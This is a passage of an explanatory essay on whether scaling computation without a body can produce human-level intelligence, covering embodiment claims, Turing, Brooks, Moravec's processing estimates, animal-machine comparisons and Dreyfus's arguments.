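# Whether scaling computation can produce human-level or greater intelligence without a body

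## What the question asks and how it arose

Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether a machine needs a body to think as well as a person. Some hold that intelligence is a matter of computation, so a large enough program with enough data could match or outdo people without a body. Others hold that human thought develops from seeing, touching and moving, and that a machine that does none of these will always lack something. The dispute is about as old as the electronic computer. It has intensified since the arrival of language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further on feedback and tasks.

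### The terms

Processing is the amount of computation that a brain or machine performs. A phone does more of it when translating a menu through the camera than when showing the time. Processing includes both the computation used to learn something and the computation used to apply what was learned. The two amounts can differ enormously. A pianist, for example, practises a piece for months and then plays it in four minutes.

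Scaling means increasing computation, data and model size while keeping the basic method the same. A bakery that buys a bigger oven and more flour but keeps its recipe is scaling. If the baker also changes the recipe and the bread improves, the baker needs further trials to tell whether the oven contributed.

Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. A cook who touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away is using her body in this sense, because what she feels makes her move and moving changes what she feels next. A disembodied system has no physical sensors or limbs of its own, even if it exchanges text, images or commands with people and software. Computers do take up space, and Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, a Santa Fe Institute workshop report, grant that every intelligent system has a body in that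 minimal sense. But having a body in that sense does not settle whether intelligence needs one that senses and acts. As Ma and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, engineers can move a computation from one machine to another and get the same result, so the casing and chips do not contribute to it in the way a hand or an eye might.

Their title also uses a term essential to the dispute, "grounding", which means whatever connects symbols, such as words, to the things they stand for. A child who has bitten into a lemon has one kind of connection between the word and the fruit. Much of the dispute is about whether a system that has only read about lemons has any connection at all.

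Human-level intelligence is the ability to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator falls far short of this, even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. An example of the breadth required is a new office clerk, who within a few weeks can answer letters, trace a billing error and calm an angry supplier. Unless otherwise noted, the definition excludes physical tasks such as making a bed, because a system without limbs would fail at them for reasons that have little to do with its mind.

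Other definitions of intelligence can lead to different answers. Ma and Narayanan collect five from the literature. One, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, equates intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Another, by the AI researcher François Chollet, equates it with how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Suppose a machine without a body needs a thousand times more experience than a child to reach the same competence. It may be the child's equal by Legg and Hutter's definition, but it is much less intelligent by Chollet's.

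### Four claims about the body

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often turns up as support for another.

The boldest claim is that any intelligence requires a body. Because this claim is universal, a single system that never had a body and matched people across cognitive tasks would refute it. Defenders can reply that such a system only appears to think, or that it borrowed its competence from the people who wrote its training text. The first reply can protect the claim from any evidence about performance, but it turns the claim into one about what thinking is. Defenders who give the second reply accept that the system itself can do without a body, as long as the people it learned from had bodies.

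A more modest position, the developmental claim, holds that a system needs a body while it learns but not afterwards. Adults given drugs that block the junctions between nerve and muscle cannot move, but they remain conscious and report little loss of mental ability. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa cited these patients at the Santa Fe workshop, and another participant added people with locked-in syndrome, some of whom have written books by blinking. These cases are evidence against the view that thinking requires continuous bodily interaction with the world, but not against the developmental claim, since all these people had acquired their minds by moving about. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi denied that such exceptional cases show external factors to be irrelevant to what thoughts are about.

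The developmental claim would be false if a learner that never acted on the physical world became as capable as one that did. Several people at the workshop proposed testing roughly this by recording what infants see and hear and training a machine on the recordings. Millhouse and colleagues report that participants disagreed about the likely result. Some were optimistic. The psychologist Linda Smith thought the method might work but might not give the machine an infant's general capacity for learning, because infants shape their own lessons by choosing what to look at and pick up. Others doubted that second-hand data could ever do as well, arguing that a learner must intervene in the world to find out what causes what. Even a success would be ambiguous, because the recordings would come from a child with a body, and the machine would have relied on that body in place of its own.

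The physical-skill claim is that a body matters only for physical skills such as tying shoelaces or carrying a tray. Part of this is trivially true, because tying a lace requires hands or something that can do their job. The part worth testing is whether a body is needed to learn these skills but not others. If disembodied systems kept failing at tasks with no physical content, such as checking a contract, and neither more data nor more computation helped, the body would seem to matter more widely than the claim allows. It would matter less than the claim allows if a system that had learned only from text and video could control an unfamiliar robot and tie a lace at the first attempt.

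The mildest claim is that a body is unnecessary but makes learning more efficient. Ma and Narayanan hold a version of it for physical intuition, such as a feel for weight and falling. They cite systems that have learned physical concepts, including gravity, from visual data alone, and argue that enough data and computation could supply the rest. They also concede that learning without a body is extremely inefficient and that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way" to acquire such intuition. The computer scientist Percy Liang gave the workshop a small piece of supporting evidence: labelling the actions in picture sequences, such as the steps of making a sandwich, mostly shortened a model's training and did less for its final performance. The claim would be wrong if learners with and without bodies needed the same amount of data to reach the same level. It would also be wrong if learners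 without bodies stopped improving at a lower level than the others, however much data they received, because a body would then affect how much they could learn as well as how efficiently.

A person can hold both the physical-skill claim and the cost claim, but the necessity claim excludes both. The observation that babies learn by handling things fits the developmental claim and the cost claim equally well. It does not establish the necessity claim, and the usual mistake is to assume that it does. If learning without a body were possible but took more computation than anyone could ever buy, the cost claim would be true, but an engineer would still do better to act on the necessity claim. Participants at Santa Fe disagreed about what is necessary in principle but agreed much more often about what would be useful in practice.

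### Fixed bodies, missing bodies and the cases between

"More processing without more body" can describe two different experiments. One enlarges the brain but keeps the body fixed, as if a cat had ten times as many neurons in the same body. The other removes the body altogether, as with a language model.

Results from giving a robot more computation do not carry over to a language model. When a faster chip makes a robot vacuum clean better, the old chip was limiting it, but all its information about the room still comes from its wheels and bumpers. Extra computation can extract more from the signals that arrive, but it cannot supply signals that the sensors never collect. A language model raises a different problem because it has no sensors to limit it and is trained on an immense written record from people who could sense the world.

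There are at least two intermediate cases between having a physical body and having none. One is simulated embodiment, in which a program controls a body inside a simulated world, where it can push things and watch them fall. Ma and Narayanan describe this as a middle position in the debate, and associate it with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and a group led by Yonatan Bisk. Simulation also lets researchers vary the body itself, which is hard to do with animals. Nick Cheney, who evolves virtual creatures at the University of Vermont, told the Santa Fe workshop that when bodies and controllers evolve together, the process tends to get stuck on a few early designs, because a new body performs badly until its controller has adapted to it. Better designs appeared when he alternated long, slow periods of change in the body with short, fast periods of change in the controller. Cheney concluded that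 brains and bodies cannot be optimised in isolation. If so, experiments that enlarge only one of them should be interpreted with caution.

The other intermediate case is a software agent that uses tools. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that browses the web, keeps files as memory, writes its own programs and tries to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or build small utilities, compare what each earns, and shift its effort accordingly. It has no limbs or position in space, yet its actions change what it perceives next. A human helper moves the money and gets past websites that block automated visitors, so the agent sometimes relies on someone with a body, though it must come up with all the ideas itself.

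A tool-using agent can act on its surroundings without being a material object, so it separates two things that a physical body always supplies together. If such agents succeed where a model that only predicts text fails, then the text model lacked interaction rather than a physical body. Ma and Narayanan take this view, arguing that intelligence requires grounding, that understanding cause and effect also requires interaction, and that a digital environment with consistent rules can provide both. Someone who thinks that weight, friction and injury matter in themselves will not accept the agent as a substitute for a body, and will look instead to a simulated body or a real one.

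### What "scaling alone" excludes

The phrase "scaling alone" rules out new algorithms, and few real advances meet that condition. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives three reasons why deep neural networks, which had existed since the 1970s, began to succeed around 2010: huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips, and innovations in training methods. The first two are matters of scale, but no one can tell from the outcome how much the third contributed.

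Definitions in the literature are often looser. Bakshi (2026), who argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that scaling alone cannot produce general intelligence, describes the scaling hypothesis as the claim that larger models, more data and more computation will lead there, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". That qualification makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its supporters can count almost any later invention as a refinement. The same problem arose at the Santa Fe workshop when Liang defended large models trained on broad data. Participants were unsure which changes would still count as scaling. Adding images to text seemed to be a difference in kind, and Liang was open to making such a model part of a robot's control system. Millhouse and colleagues remark that if progress required changes like these, people who stress embodiment could fairly claim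 to have been right.

A clean test of scaling changes a system's size and keeps its method the same. When a new system is both larger and built differently, it helps to compare it with a small system built the new way and a large one built the old way. Laboratories seldom publish both comparisons. Without them, a gain over last year's model is evidence about embodiment, because it shows that machines without bodies can do more than before, but it leaves open whether size was the reason. If a system without a body reached human-level intelligence through a new algorithm, it would refute the claim that a body is necessary but would not support the claim that scaling alone is enough.

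### From Turing to language models

The mathematician Alan Turing considered building thinking machines both with and without bodies before artificial intelligence existed as a field. In a 1948 report that went unpublished for about two decades, he proposed replacing the parts of a man one by one with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels. He called this probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine but set it aside as too slow and impractical. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Turing recommended seeing what a brain more or less without a body could do in games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics, a list that anticipated much of the field's work in its first decade.

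Two years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He chose typing to separate a person's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. At the end of the paper he suggested two ways to begin: work on an abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. He wrote that the pupil could manage without legs and perhaps without eyes, citing Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as proof that education needs only some channel of communication in both directions. (Keller could still touch and move, so her case does not show complete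 independence from the body.) Turing did not expect storage to be the obstacle either. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he would have been surprised if the game required more than 10^9, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough and the problem was mainly one of programming, which differs from the thesis that scaling alone is enough.

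Research mostly took the abstract approach, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out its founding principles in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, meaning physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Their physical symbol system hypothesis states that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent thing will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any symbol system of sufficient size can be "organized further" to show general intelligence, so they, like Turing, called for organisation as well as size. Their definition also connects the machine to the world, since an expression designates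 an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. But they put no condition on how the system interacts with the object, and a keyboard would serve as well as a hand. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

In the mid-1980s a number of robot builders rejected the symbolic approach to AI, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long attacked from outside the field. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the rival physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. The robot builders also disputed the need for heavy computation. Two of Brooks's robots, converted toy cars that wandered about, chased moving objects and stopped short of hitting them, ran on a single chip with 256 logic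 gates. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted the demand for complete agents in real surroundings but argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed operating systems and databases as environments for agents, an idea from which tool-using language models descend.

Neural networks then displaced symbolic programs, but Mitchell observes that their builders also generally assumed that intelligence arises from the structure and activity of the brain alone. She quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicting that hardware would close the gap between networks with billions of connections and a brain with trillions. The computer scientist Richard Sutton turned the success of scale into a general rule he called the bitter lesson, and that success was most visible in language. Bakshi cites the 2020 demonstration by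 Tom Brown and colleagues that a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, could learn a new task from a few examples. Researchers had meanwhile fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from size, data and computation. In 2021 Mitchell compared deep networks to a brain in a vat, passively taking in data, but that description no longer fits models that run programs and search the web. By 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had reported that language models pass the Turing test, a result that Ma and Narayanan treat as an existence proof that text statistics suffice for producing convincing language. Turing deliberately designed the test to exclude sight and physical skill, so a machine can pass it without ever having handled an object.

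## Cockroach, cat, search engine and game bot compared

A test that uses only typed messages leaves out nearly everything an animal does. Another way to judge machines is to compare them with animals, for example a search engine and a game bot with a cockroach and a cat. A game bot is a program that plays a game and senses and acts only within it. The best game bots beat every human, and search engines work faster than any librarian. But a cockroach can find food, escape danger and breed, while the machines can do nothing outside their jobs. This comparison might suggest that processing matters little, since the machines have plenty of it, and that the body matters most, since the animals have bodies and the machines do not.

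Big Think's article *What animals is A.I. currently smarter than?* makes nearly the same comparison. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) comes close to the second conclusion, attributing chatbots' current limitations to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. But nobody chose the cockroach, cat, search engine and game bot as an experiment, and comparing them is a poor test of whether intelligence needs a body.

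### The four systems

The cockroach brain has about 1.2 million neurons, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, compared with 810,000 in a worker honeybee and 100,000 in a fruit fly. About 200,000 of the cockroach's neurons on each side belong to the mushroom body, a structure that helps insects process smells and remember places. According to *Dopamine- and Tyrosine Hydroxylase-Immunoreactive Neurons in the Brain of the American Cockroach*, this is the largest number reported in any insect.

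Cockroaches also learn from experience. In *Cockroaches Show Individuality in Learning and Memory During Classical and Operant Conditioning*, Arican, Bulk and colleagues (2020) trained them to move their mouthparts in response to an odour and to choose between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. Some learned better than others. Experiments in *Multiple Representations of Space by the Cockroach, Periplaneta americana* indicate that even restrained cockroaches form memories of places, and that some of these memories can work within one half of the brain.

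A cat has about a thousand times as many neurons as a cockroach. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, dissolved brain tissue in detergent, stained the cell nuclei and counted samples under a microscope. Their 4.5-kilogram cat had a 35-gram brain with 1.2 billion neurons, including 250 million in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. They counted half the brain of a single cat and doubled the result, which is precise enough for a comparison with an insect.

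A search engine has no neurons, and it is hard to say where it begins and ends. *Web Search for a Planet* (2003) describes Google clusters of more than 15,000 ordinary personal computers that answered many queries at once. A single query used tens of billions of processor cycles. A search engine's processing could therefore mean all the processing done by the installation or only the small share used to answer one query.

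Game bots differ in whether they learn from their own experience. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on stored openings and endings, scoring rules tuned by its makers, and a search through enormous numbers of possible moves. AlphaZero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, instead started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In its matches it ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips. Neither program has a body, and both were built to win games.

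### Moravec's estimate

Comparing brains with computers requires a common unit, and the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, made the best-known attempt to supply one. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image. A program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, and the retina processes about ten images a second:

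1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 million instructions a second

Moravec put the retina's processing at 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions a second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. That is 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons.

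Scaling by mass from a 1,500-gram human brain gives the 35-gram cat brain about 2.3 million MIPS. Scaling by number of neurons gives the cat 1.2 million MIPS and the cockroach 1,200. Moravec rated insects much lower, putting insect brainpower at 1 MIPS in *Power and Presence* (1998) and likening a 100-MIPS robot to a housefly in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He rated Deep Blue's chess chips as equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, and the part of the machine that could run other programs at only about 1,000 MIPS. The chess chips' rating is slightly above the cat's rating by mass.

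All these numbers depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain resembles the retina. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so its 1,000 MIPS equal only ten instructions per second per neuron, a hundredth of the rate for the whole brain. At the retinal rate, the human brain would run at 1 million MIPS, the cat's at about 12,000 and the cockroach's at 12.

Moravec's critics raised related doubts when his article appeared. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked why faster computers should help in fields where researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge. Anders Sandberg, in the same commentary, doubted that MIPS could usefully compare very different systems, and considered the retina a poor sample because it is flat, stereotyped and highly optimised. By counting neurons, he estimated that the brain was only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina.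 He concluded that Moravec's total might be 10 or 100 times too small, although his ratio implies that it was too large. When he counted signals passing between groups of cortical neurons, he arrived at 10 billion MIPS. The estimates for one human brain therefore differ by a factor of ten thousand.

Moravec replied that mass was a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can as easily build two small neurons as one twice the size. The two measures can give very different estimates. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found about as many cortical neurons in a brown bear as in a cat, although the bear's whole brain weighed nine times as much. The bear would therefore have nine times the cat's processing if estimated by mass, but about the same if estimated by cortical neurons.

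Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the human brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chess chips had about a thirtieth of that power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov used, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called his method a "risky extrapolation" to use until something better came along.

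Current hardware shows the limits of Moravec's unit. Nvidia rates its B200, a widely used AI chip, at more than 2,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If each operation counted as one of Moravec's instructions, a single chip would equal 20 human brains or about 900 cats. But an instruction on a general-purpose computer can also fetch a number, compare two numbers or jump to another part of the program, while the chip's rating counts additions and multiplications. The chip approaches that rate only when large blocks of numbers arrive in the right order. Moravec was also estimating the speed a very efficient program would need to do the brain's work, and a chip's rating doesn't show whether anyone has written such a program.

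### Ordering the four

The figures fit into one table, but the processing row is only approximate. The cockroach's lower value comes from Moravec's rating for insects, and the cat's comes from the retinal rate. The search engine's value assumes 1,000 MIPS for each of Google's computers, roughly what Moravec gave for a high-end personal computer in 2000. AlphaZero's chips are rated in 8-bit operations, which do not convert to MIPS.

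| | Cockroach | Cat | Search engine | Game bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons or hardware | 1.2 million neurons | 1.2 billion neurons | More than 15,000 personal computers (Google, 2003) | Deep Blue: specialised chess chips. AlphaZero: four AI chips |
| Estimated processing | 1 to 1,200 MIPS | 12,000 to 2.3 million MIPS | About 15 million MIPS | Deep Blue: 3 million MIPS, for chess only. AlphaZero: about 370 trillion 8-bit operations a second |
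| Body | Legs, antennae, eyes | Legs, claws, whiskers, eyes, ears | None | None |
| Range of tasks | Foraging, escaping, mating, finding its way | The same, plus stalking prey, rearing young and living with people | Finding documents and some facts on almost any subject | Deep Blue: chess. AlphaZero: chess, Go and shogi |
| How it learns | Inherited behaviour, conditioning, memory for places | Inherited behaviour, play, practice | Engineers revise it, and it indexes new pages | Deep Blue: its makers tuned it. AlphaZero: playing against itself |

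The cockroach has the least processing power, followed by the cat, Deep Blue and the search engine. Ranking them by breadth of ability gives a different order. Deep Blue has at least as much processing power as the cat on any of these estimates, but it can only play chess. The search engine handles more subjects than any animal but does only one kind of thing with them. The two rankings agree for the animals, as the cat has more processing power than the cockroach and can do more.

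IBM provided another example of computing power without matching ability. In 2009 a team there led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of about a billion neurons and ten trillion connections, which the company described as larger in scale than a cat's cortex. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues later counted about a quarter as many neurons in a cat's cortex. The simulation ran on one of the world's largest supercomputers, much more slowly than a living brain, and produced waves of simulated activity but nothing that a cat does. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, called the announcement a hoax. He objected that the simulated neurons were points without the branching structure of real ones, and that the result did not come close even to an ant's brain.

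Matching a cat's neuron count did not produce a cat's behaviour. The missing body is not the only possible reason, because the simulation also lacked the cat's particular wiring and everything a kitten learns in its first months, and adding a body would not have supplied either.

### Search engines and six-year-olds

In *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, Liu and Shi (2015) used a single 100-point scale to score 50 search engines, tested in 2014, and 150 people aged 6, 12 or 18. Google scored highest among the search engines, with 26.5. The six-year-olds scored 55.5, the twelve-year-olds 84.5 and the eighteen-year-olds 97.

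The test had 15 parts in four groups. The group on taking in knowledge tested whether a system could accept the sum "1+1=?" typed, spoken or drawn, and the group on giving it back tested whether it could answer in each of those forms. The mastery group covered facts, translation, arithmetic and putting things in order, with questions such as which river is the longest. The innovation group included making up a story about a panda, a rainbow and a hunter, and working out the weather from a street full of umbrellas. Each part had either one question or four. A search engine scored nothing on a question if its first result did not contain the correct answer.

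Liu and Shi asked 20 psychologists to set the weights, which came to 60 per cent for innovation, 20 for mastery, and 10 each for taking in and giving back knowledge. Google scored zero on all five innovation parts. On the other parts combined, it beat the six-year-olds by 26.5 points to 25.5, so the children's entire lead came from 20 questions about stories, analogies and guesses. Google would have finished ahead if mastery had counted for more than about 54 per cent, with the other weights reduced in proportion. The children's scores also warrant caution because each is a multiple of 25, which plain averages over 50 children would hardly ever be.

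Such a scale measures how well something answers people's questions in a form that people can mark. It is reasonable to want this from a search engine, but marking its first result as if it were a child's own story tests it on a task it was not built for. Animals such as cats do even worse. A cat cannot read "1+1=?" or name the longest river, so it would score close to zero, far below Google, although anyone who watched both in a garden would rank the cat higher.

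*Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) reported that Google's score had reached 47.28 by 2016. The children's score listed beside it, 55.5, still dated from 2014. If the weights had not changed, only 40 points were available outside innovation, so Google must have earned at least 7 points for innovation, where it had previously scored nothing. The total does not show whether extra computation, better software or more data produced the gain.

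Liu and colleagues also sorted systems into grades, with equally odd results. They put AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, in grade 3, the same grade as home computers and mobile phones. Some websites reached grade 4 because they can share knowledge over a network.

In the same year they revised the scale. *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) added the abilities to travel to a specified place and to change the physical world. (It also printed the 2016 scores under the year 2014, evidently by mistake.) Having a body earned almost no marks on the old scale, but a system without one now loses marks from the start. Neither version can show how much a body contributes to the rest of intelligence, because the designers decided in advance how much a body would count.

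### Why neither conclusion follows

Deep Blue had a great deal of processing power but was still narrow, so processing power alone does not guarantee broad ability. This does not show that processing power matters little. Chess programs improved as they searched more positions, and Moravec reported that robot vision could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS, though he added that the programs also changed, from hand-crafted rules towards learning from data.

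The animals in this group have bodies and a wide range of abilities, and the machines have neither. This fits the case for the body, but the animals and machines also differ in how they learn, where they came from and what they are for. With four cases and at least five differences, the comparison cannot show which difference accounts for the animals' wider range of abilities. Their origins, for example, could also explain it. A cockroach's ancestors all had to feed, escape and breed, and an insect that could do only one of these would have left no descendants. Deep Blue was built to play chess, so its designers had no reason to make it forage.

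A fifth case, the driverless car, breaks the pattern because it has a body with wheels, cameras and brakes, yet is about as narrow as a search engine. Winfield (2017) made a wider comparison in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, rating animals and robots on four kinds of intelligence: the kind that a body's shape and materials provide, the collective behaviour of swarms, an individual's ability to respond and learn by itself, and the ability to learn from others. None of his robots scored on more than two, while the animals he compared with people scored on at least three. He admitted that the values were guesses. The robots all had bodies, yet he judged that no robot showed even a small fraction of the skills animals use to survive. He blamed the immaturity of the field and laboratories' habit of working on one kind of intelligence at a time.

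Neither a body nor processing guarantees breadth. A search engine and a chess machine are weak evidence about whether breadth is possible without a body, because nobody tried to make them broad. Language models are a better test, since they have no bodies and their makers want them to handle almost any task that people can put into words.

### Separating processing from the body

A fair test would compare four versions of one system, with more or less processing and with or without a body. All four would use the same learning method and face the same tasks. The table gives invented scores for two possible outcomes.

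| | Outcome 1: less processing | Outcome 1: more processing | Outcome 2: less processing | Outcome 2: more processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No body | 20 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Body | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

In outcome 1, extra processing adds 30 points whether or not there is a body, and a body adds 10 whatever the processing. It would then be fair to say that processing matters more, at least for these tasks and these amounts. In outcome 2, extra processing adds nothing without a body and 30 points with one. Statisticians call this an interaction, and they measure it by subtracting one gain from the other:

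(60 − 30) − (20 − 20) = 30

The same sum for outcome 1 gives zero. When the interaction is large, the factors cannot meaningfully be ranked by importance, because the outcome depends on their combination.

The original four systems do not fill this design because none has both little processing and no body. The cockroach has a body and little processing, the cat has a body and more processing, and the search engine and game bot have plenty of processing and no body. A pocket calculator could fill the gap, but the calculator, the cockroach and the cat would still differ in far more than the two factors under test.

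Robots are better than animals for measuring the effects of a change of body because, as *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) points out, they are much easier to manipulate and monitor. An engineer can give the same robot a slower processor or stiffer legs, which nobody can do to a cat. A simulated body would be cheaper than a robot, but the results would depend on how faithfully the simulation reproduces friction, weight and damage.

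Even then, the version without a body might do badly only because it had sensed less, since a body gives a learner information as well as limbs. Recordings of everything the other version sensed would reduce that problem. But like the infant recordings proposed at Santa Fe, they would not let the learner choose its own actions.

Removing a body without changing the amount of processing is also hard, because a body's shape and material do some of the work that the brain or controller would otherwise have to do. Researchers call this morphological computation. Winfield describes a robot gripper made from a balloon full of coffee grounds. The balloon moulds itself to an object, then a pump sucks out the air and the grounds lock solid around the object. A mechanical hand needs complicated control to do the same job. If the balloon's contribution counts as processing, removing the balloon changes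 both the body and the amount of processing, and if it doesn't count, the processing figure for the version with a body leaves out the balloon's contribution.

The choice of tasks could also determine the result. The versions with bodies would have an advantage on tasks involving doors and stairs, but might have none on tasks involving contracts and equations. Researchers would have to report the two kinds of task separately, since few people doubt that a body helps with physical tasks.

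### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Some writers would reject the comparison because they think intelligence is not a single quantity. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a cat and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, and a search engine stores every word on billions of pages. Kelly therefore considered the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He added that evolution provides no ranking either, since cockroaches and people have equally long lines of ancestors.

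The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more precise in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in environments. But the possible goals and environments are very numerous, and there is no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. Equally sensible weights can therefore produce very different scores. In Liu and Shi's test, for example, a different weight for mastery would have put Google above the six-year-olds.

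Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore warn against concluding that a system lacks general intelligence because it makes a bizarre mistake on one task, or that it has general intelligence because it scores well on one kind of test. Language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, but the two philosophers deny that this makes them generally intelligent. They also think it unfair to judge a system in surroundings that do not suit it, just as it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge people by how they manage in the sea. By that standard, a search engine's inability to dodge a shoe is very little evidence about its intelligence.

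The objection is convincing against any claim that a cat is twice as intelligent as a search engine, but it does not make every comparison meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This can be true without a single scale, because a system that can do everything another can, and more, is broader however the tasks are weighted. An ordinary adult can learn to play legal chess, cook a meal and comfort a friend, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Deep Blue was far better at chess, but breadth depends on how many kinds of task a system can do at all, not on how well it does them.

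The method is limited when neither system can do everything the other can, as with a cat that catches mice and a search engine that finds documents. Which of them is broader then depends on how one counts tasks, since a cat might have a dozen abilities on one way of counting and thousands on another. Winfield met the same problem when he considered scoring a robot by the number of actions it can choose between. He could not say whether an action should be as small as switching on a motor or as large as driving to a charging station.

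Judging whether a machine has human-level intelligence requires comparing it with people on each of a broad list of cognitive tasks, but doesn't require an overall score. People can disagree about which tasks belong on the list and how many a machine may fail. But a machine that matched people on every cognitive task anyone proposed would meet the definition however the tasks were weighted, and Deep Blue, which could only play chess, would fail any version of it.

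## Arguments that intelligence needs a body

Comparing existing animals and machines cannot isolate what a body contributes, so people who think intelligence needs a body have relied mostly on argument. Their conclusions are often stronger than their premises allow. Some arguments meant to prove that intelligence is impossible without a body support only the claim that a learner needs a body while it learns. Others support only the claim that a body makes learning more efficient, or that physical skills require one.

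### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in the 1960s, when its programs consisted of rules that people had written. He drew attention to skilled coping, his name for how a practised person handles a situation without stopping to think. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at. After a few years she changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, and probably could not state a rule.

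Dreyfus argued that people do nearly everything, including noticing what matters in a conversation, with skill that nobody can turn into a complete set of rules, because every rule needs further rules about when it applies. For example, a rule telling drivers to shift up a gear at 20 miles an hour fails on a steep hill, and an exception for steep hills fails when the hill is about to end. If a computer can do only what its rules spell out, it can never have this skill, on which human intelligence depends.

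Neural networks undermine the premise that a computer's skill must come from hand-written rules. A network follows rules for multiplying, adding and adjusting numbers, but its skill develops during training. AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules of chess and no advice on how to play well. Dreyfus was right about the limits of hand-written rules, but those limits are no reason to think a machine needs a body.

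Dreyfus's later version of the argument does concern the body. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he accepted that networks could learn without explicit rules, but pointed out that a learner can generalise from any set of examples in many ways. He thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body, able to move and get hurt in similar ways. This would support the necessity claim, at least for intelligence that resembles ours. But language models, which have neither needs nor bodies, now pick out what matters in a question about a bereavement or a leaking roof. They learned to do so from people who have both. This leaves a weak form of the developmental claim, in which the bodies needed for learning can be those of the people a system learns from.

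Ma and Narayanan answer a related worry, which they trace to Dreyfus, that the physical world contains more detail than symbols can convey. Part of their answer is the sampling theorem associated with the engineer Claude Shannon. If a signal contains no frequency above *f*, slightly more than 2*f* samples a second are enough to reconstruct it exactly. A compact disc holds 44,100 samples a second, which covers frequencies up to about 22,000 cycles a second, above the human hearing limit of about 20,000. The theorem shows that numbers can carry everything an ear picks up, but not that text can, since nobody has described the sound of a gearbox in that much detail. A machine may therefore need recordings as well as text, but people can make the recordings for it.

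### The world as its own model

In a classic exercise for symbolic AI, a monkey has to reach some bananas by climbing on a box. The program receives a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks objected that this description suits only one task. Deciding whether the bananas are rotten would require a different one, so no perception system can deliver a description that serves every purpose. Because the world is always up to date and contains every detail, Brooks concluded that a machine should look at it often instead of reasoning about a stored copy. Such a machine would need sensors and motors, and he ruled out typed input and output as substitutes.

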